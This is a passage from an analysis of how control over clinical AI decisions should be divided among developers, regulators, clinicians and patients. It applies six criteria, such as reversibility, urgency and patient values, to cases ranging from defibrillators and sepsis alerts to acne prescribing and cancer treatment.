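3. Clinicians can trace and understand its outputs well enough to judge when they don't fit.
4. Patients know when AI is involved, what it is for and what its limits are.
5. Clinicians choose which of the hospital's tools to use in each case.

The second requirement is the most practical. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want disagreeing with the software to be as easy as agreeing, which a hospital could check by timing both. If imaging software moved on automatically when a radiologist accepted a finding but required a written reason when she disagreed, the extra work would push her towards agreement even though she was formally free to refuse.

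However, their argument gives the clinician a role that could often belong to the patient. A patient who understands the options can decide what should be done, and software could help by asking about her goals. The clinician's judgement may also be less independent than the theory needs, because a clinician who is free to disagree with the AI may see no reason to. Omeljančiuk and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that clinicians make errors in 5% to 30% of decisions because they uncritically accept AI that confirms their first assessment.

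They reply that the decision should come from a dialogue between doctor and patient, and that hospitals have to protect the time and freedom it needs. This is a strong argument for protecting that dialogue, but a much weaker one for having a doctor sign every output, since many outputs raise no question about the patient's values.

### Six criteria for dividing control

The proposals rely on six criteria, each of which affects control in a different way:

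- **Time available.** If there is no time for approval, people have to exercise control beforehand, through design and testing.
- **Reversibility.** If staff can undo a mistake, later review may be enough.
- **How easily someone notices an error.** A clinician can check for errors that show in one case. Someone with data on many patients has to look for the rest.
- **Measured performance.** The comparison should include the machine alone, the clinician alone and the two together.
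- **Dependence on the patient's values.** The more the right choice depends on them, the more control the patient needs.
- **Power to change the system.** Whoever can change the target, threshold or staffing should have to act on what the checks find.

Applied to five decisions, they give these results:

| | Defibrillator shock | Retinopathy screening | Sepsis alert | Acne prescription | Cancer treatment |
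|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Minutes at most | Usually weeks | Hours or less | Days | Usually days or weeks |
| Reversibility | Very low | High for false alarms, low for lost sight | Low for late treatment | Usually high | Often low |
| Would someone notice an error? | Rarely at the scene | Missed cases may stay hidden for a year | Often only once the patient gets worse | Usually, if the skin reacts | Hard to tell, even afterwards |
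| Measured performance | Strong | Strong for this one disease | Varies by hospital | Early and limited | Depends on the goal |
| Patient's values | Matter if they refused resuscitation | Matter little | Matter for the goal of care | Matter somewhat | Matter greatly |
| Who can change the system | Developer | Developer | Developer and hospital | Developer, within the state's terms | Developer |

No formula combines the six, and people can reasonably weigh them differently. The table below gives one defensible division of control.

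| Decision | Who sets the terms | Who decides on the case | Who checks | Where the proposals disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defibrillator shock | Developer and regulator | The device and the bystander | Emergency services and developer, from recordings | A rule that a physician must approve would cost lives |
| Retinopathy screening | Developer and regulator | Software makes the diagnosis; patient and clinician arrange care | Eye specialists, on a sample of negative results | The AMA's June policies favour a physician's judgement; its October framework could allow autonomy |
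| Sepsis alert | Hospital, with the developer | Nurse and doctor | Hospital, including missed cases | The WMA requires a physician; urgency favours faster action |
| Acne prescription | State, with independent doctors | Software, or a doctor for referred cases | Doctors independent of the company | The AMA opposes autonomous decisions; licensing would permit them |
| Cancer treatment | Patient sets the goal, with the doctor's help | Patient and doctor | Hospital, against patients' goals and outcomes | Whether a patient may refuse the tool |

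For a defibrillator shock, the short time available and strong test results outweigh the fact that nobody can undo a mistake. The bystander still decides whether to attach the pads, because the device has no information about whether the patient has refused resuscitation. If the people present know that he has, they have to leave the pads off.

Retinopathy screening needs a check on negative results, because specialists already re-examine the positive ones. In IDx-DR's trial, 25 of the 581 people whom the software cleared had more than mild disease. At that rate, specialists who fully examined 100 people with negative results would find about four missed cases. This would reveal far more than asking a primary care doctor to approve each result.

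The criteria conflict most over sepsis. Delay is dangerous, which argues for letting the software act, but the software's performance varies and unnecessary antibiotics can cause harm. A hospital could let the software order a blood test by default, unless the nurse cancels it, and leave the decision to give antibiotics to a doctor. This applies Ficuciello and colleagues' idea of a short veto to the step that does the least harm if it is wrong. The hospital would also have to look for septic patients who never triggered an alert.

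Waiting a day for an acne cream does little harm, so urgency does not justify removing a doctor's prior review. The case for letting the AI prescribe on its own depends on the short list of drugs, their mild and reversible side effects, and the AI's measured performance. These conditions suit a limited licence well. The exception is when a patient's condition makes a treatment unsafe, as pregnancy does with some acne drugs. The rules that block those prescriptions need much stricter testing than the choice between two creams.

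The best cancer treatment depends on what the patient wants from it, so neither better accuracy nor a licence can settle the decision. The WMA thinks patients should be able, where feasible, to refuse AI and ask for an assessment by humans alone. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue instead that a patient's right to refuse treatment should not extend to limiting which diagnostic or decision-support tools a clinician uses to provide safe care. The WMA's position is more convincing for cancer treatment, because there is usually time to weigh the options without software, and the patient bears most of the harm if the advice is worse without it. In an emergency, however, a clinician may be unable to provide safe care without the tool.
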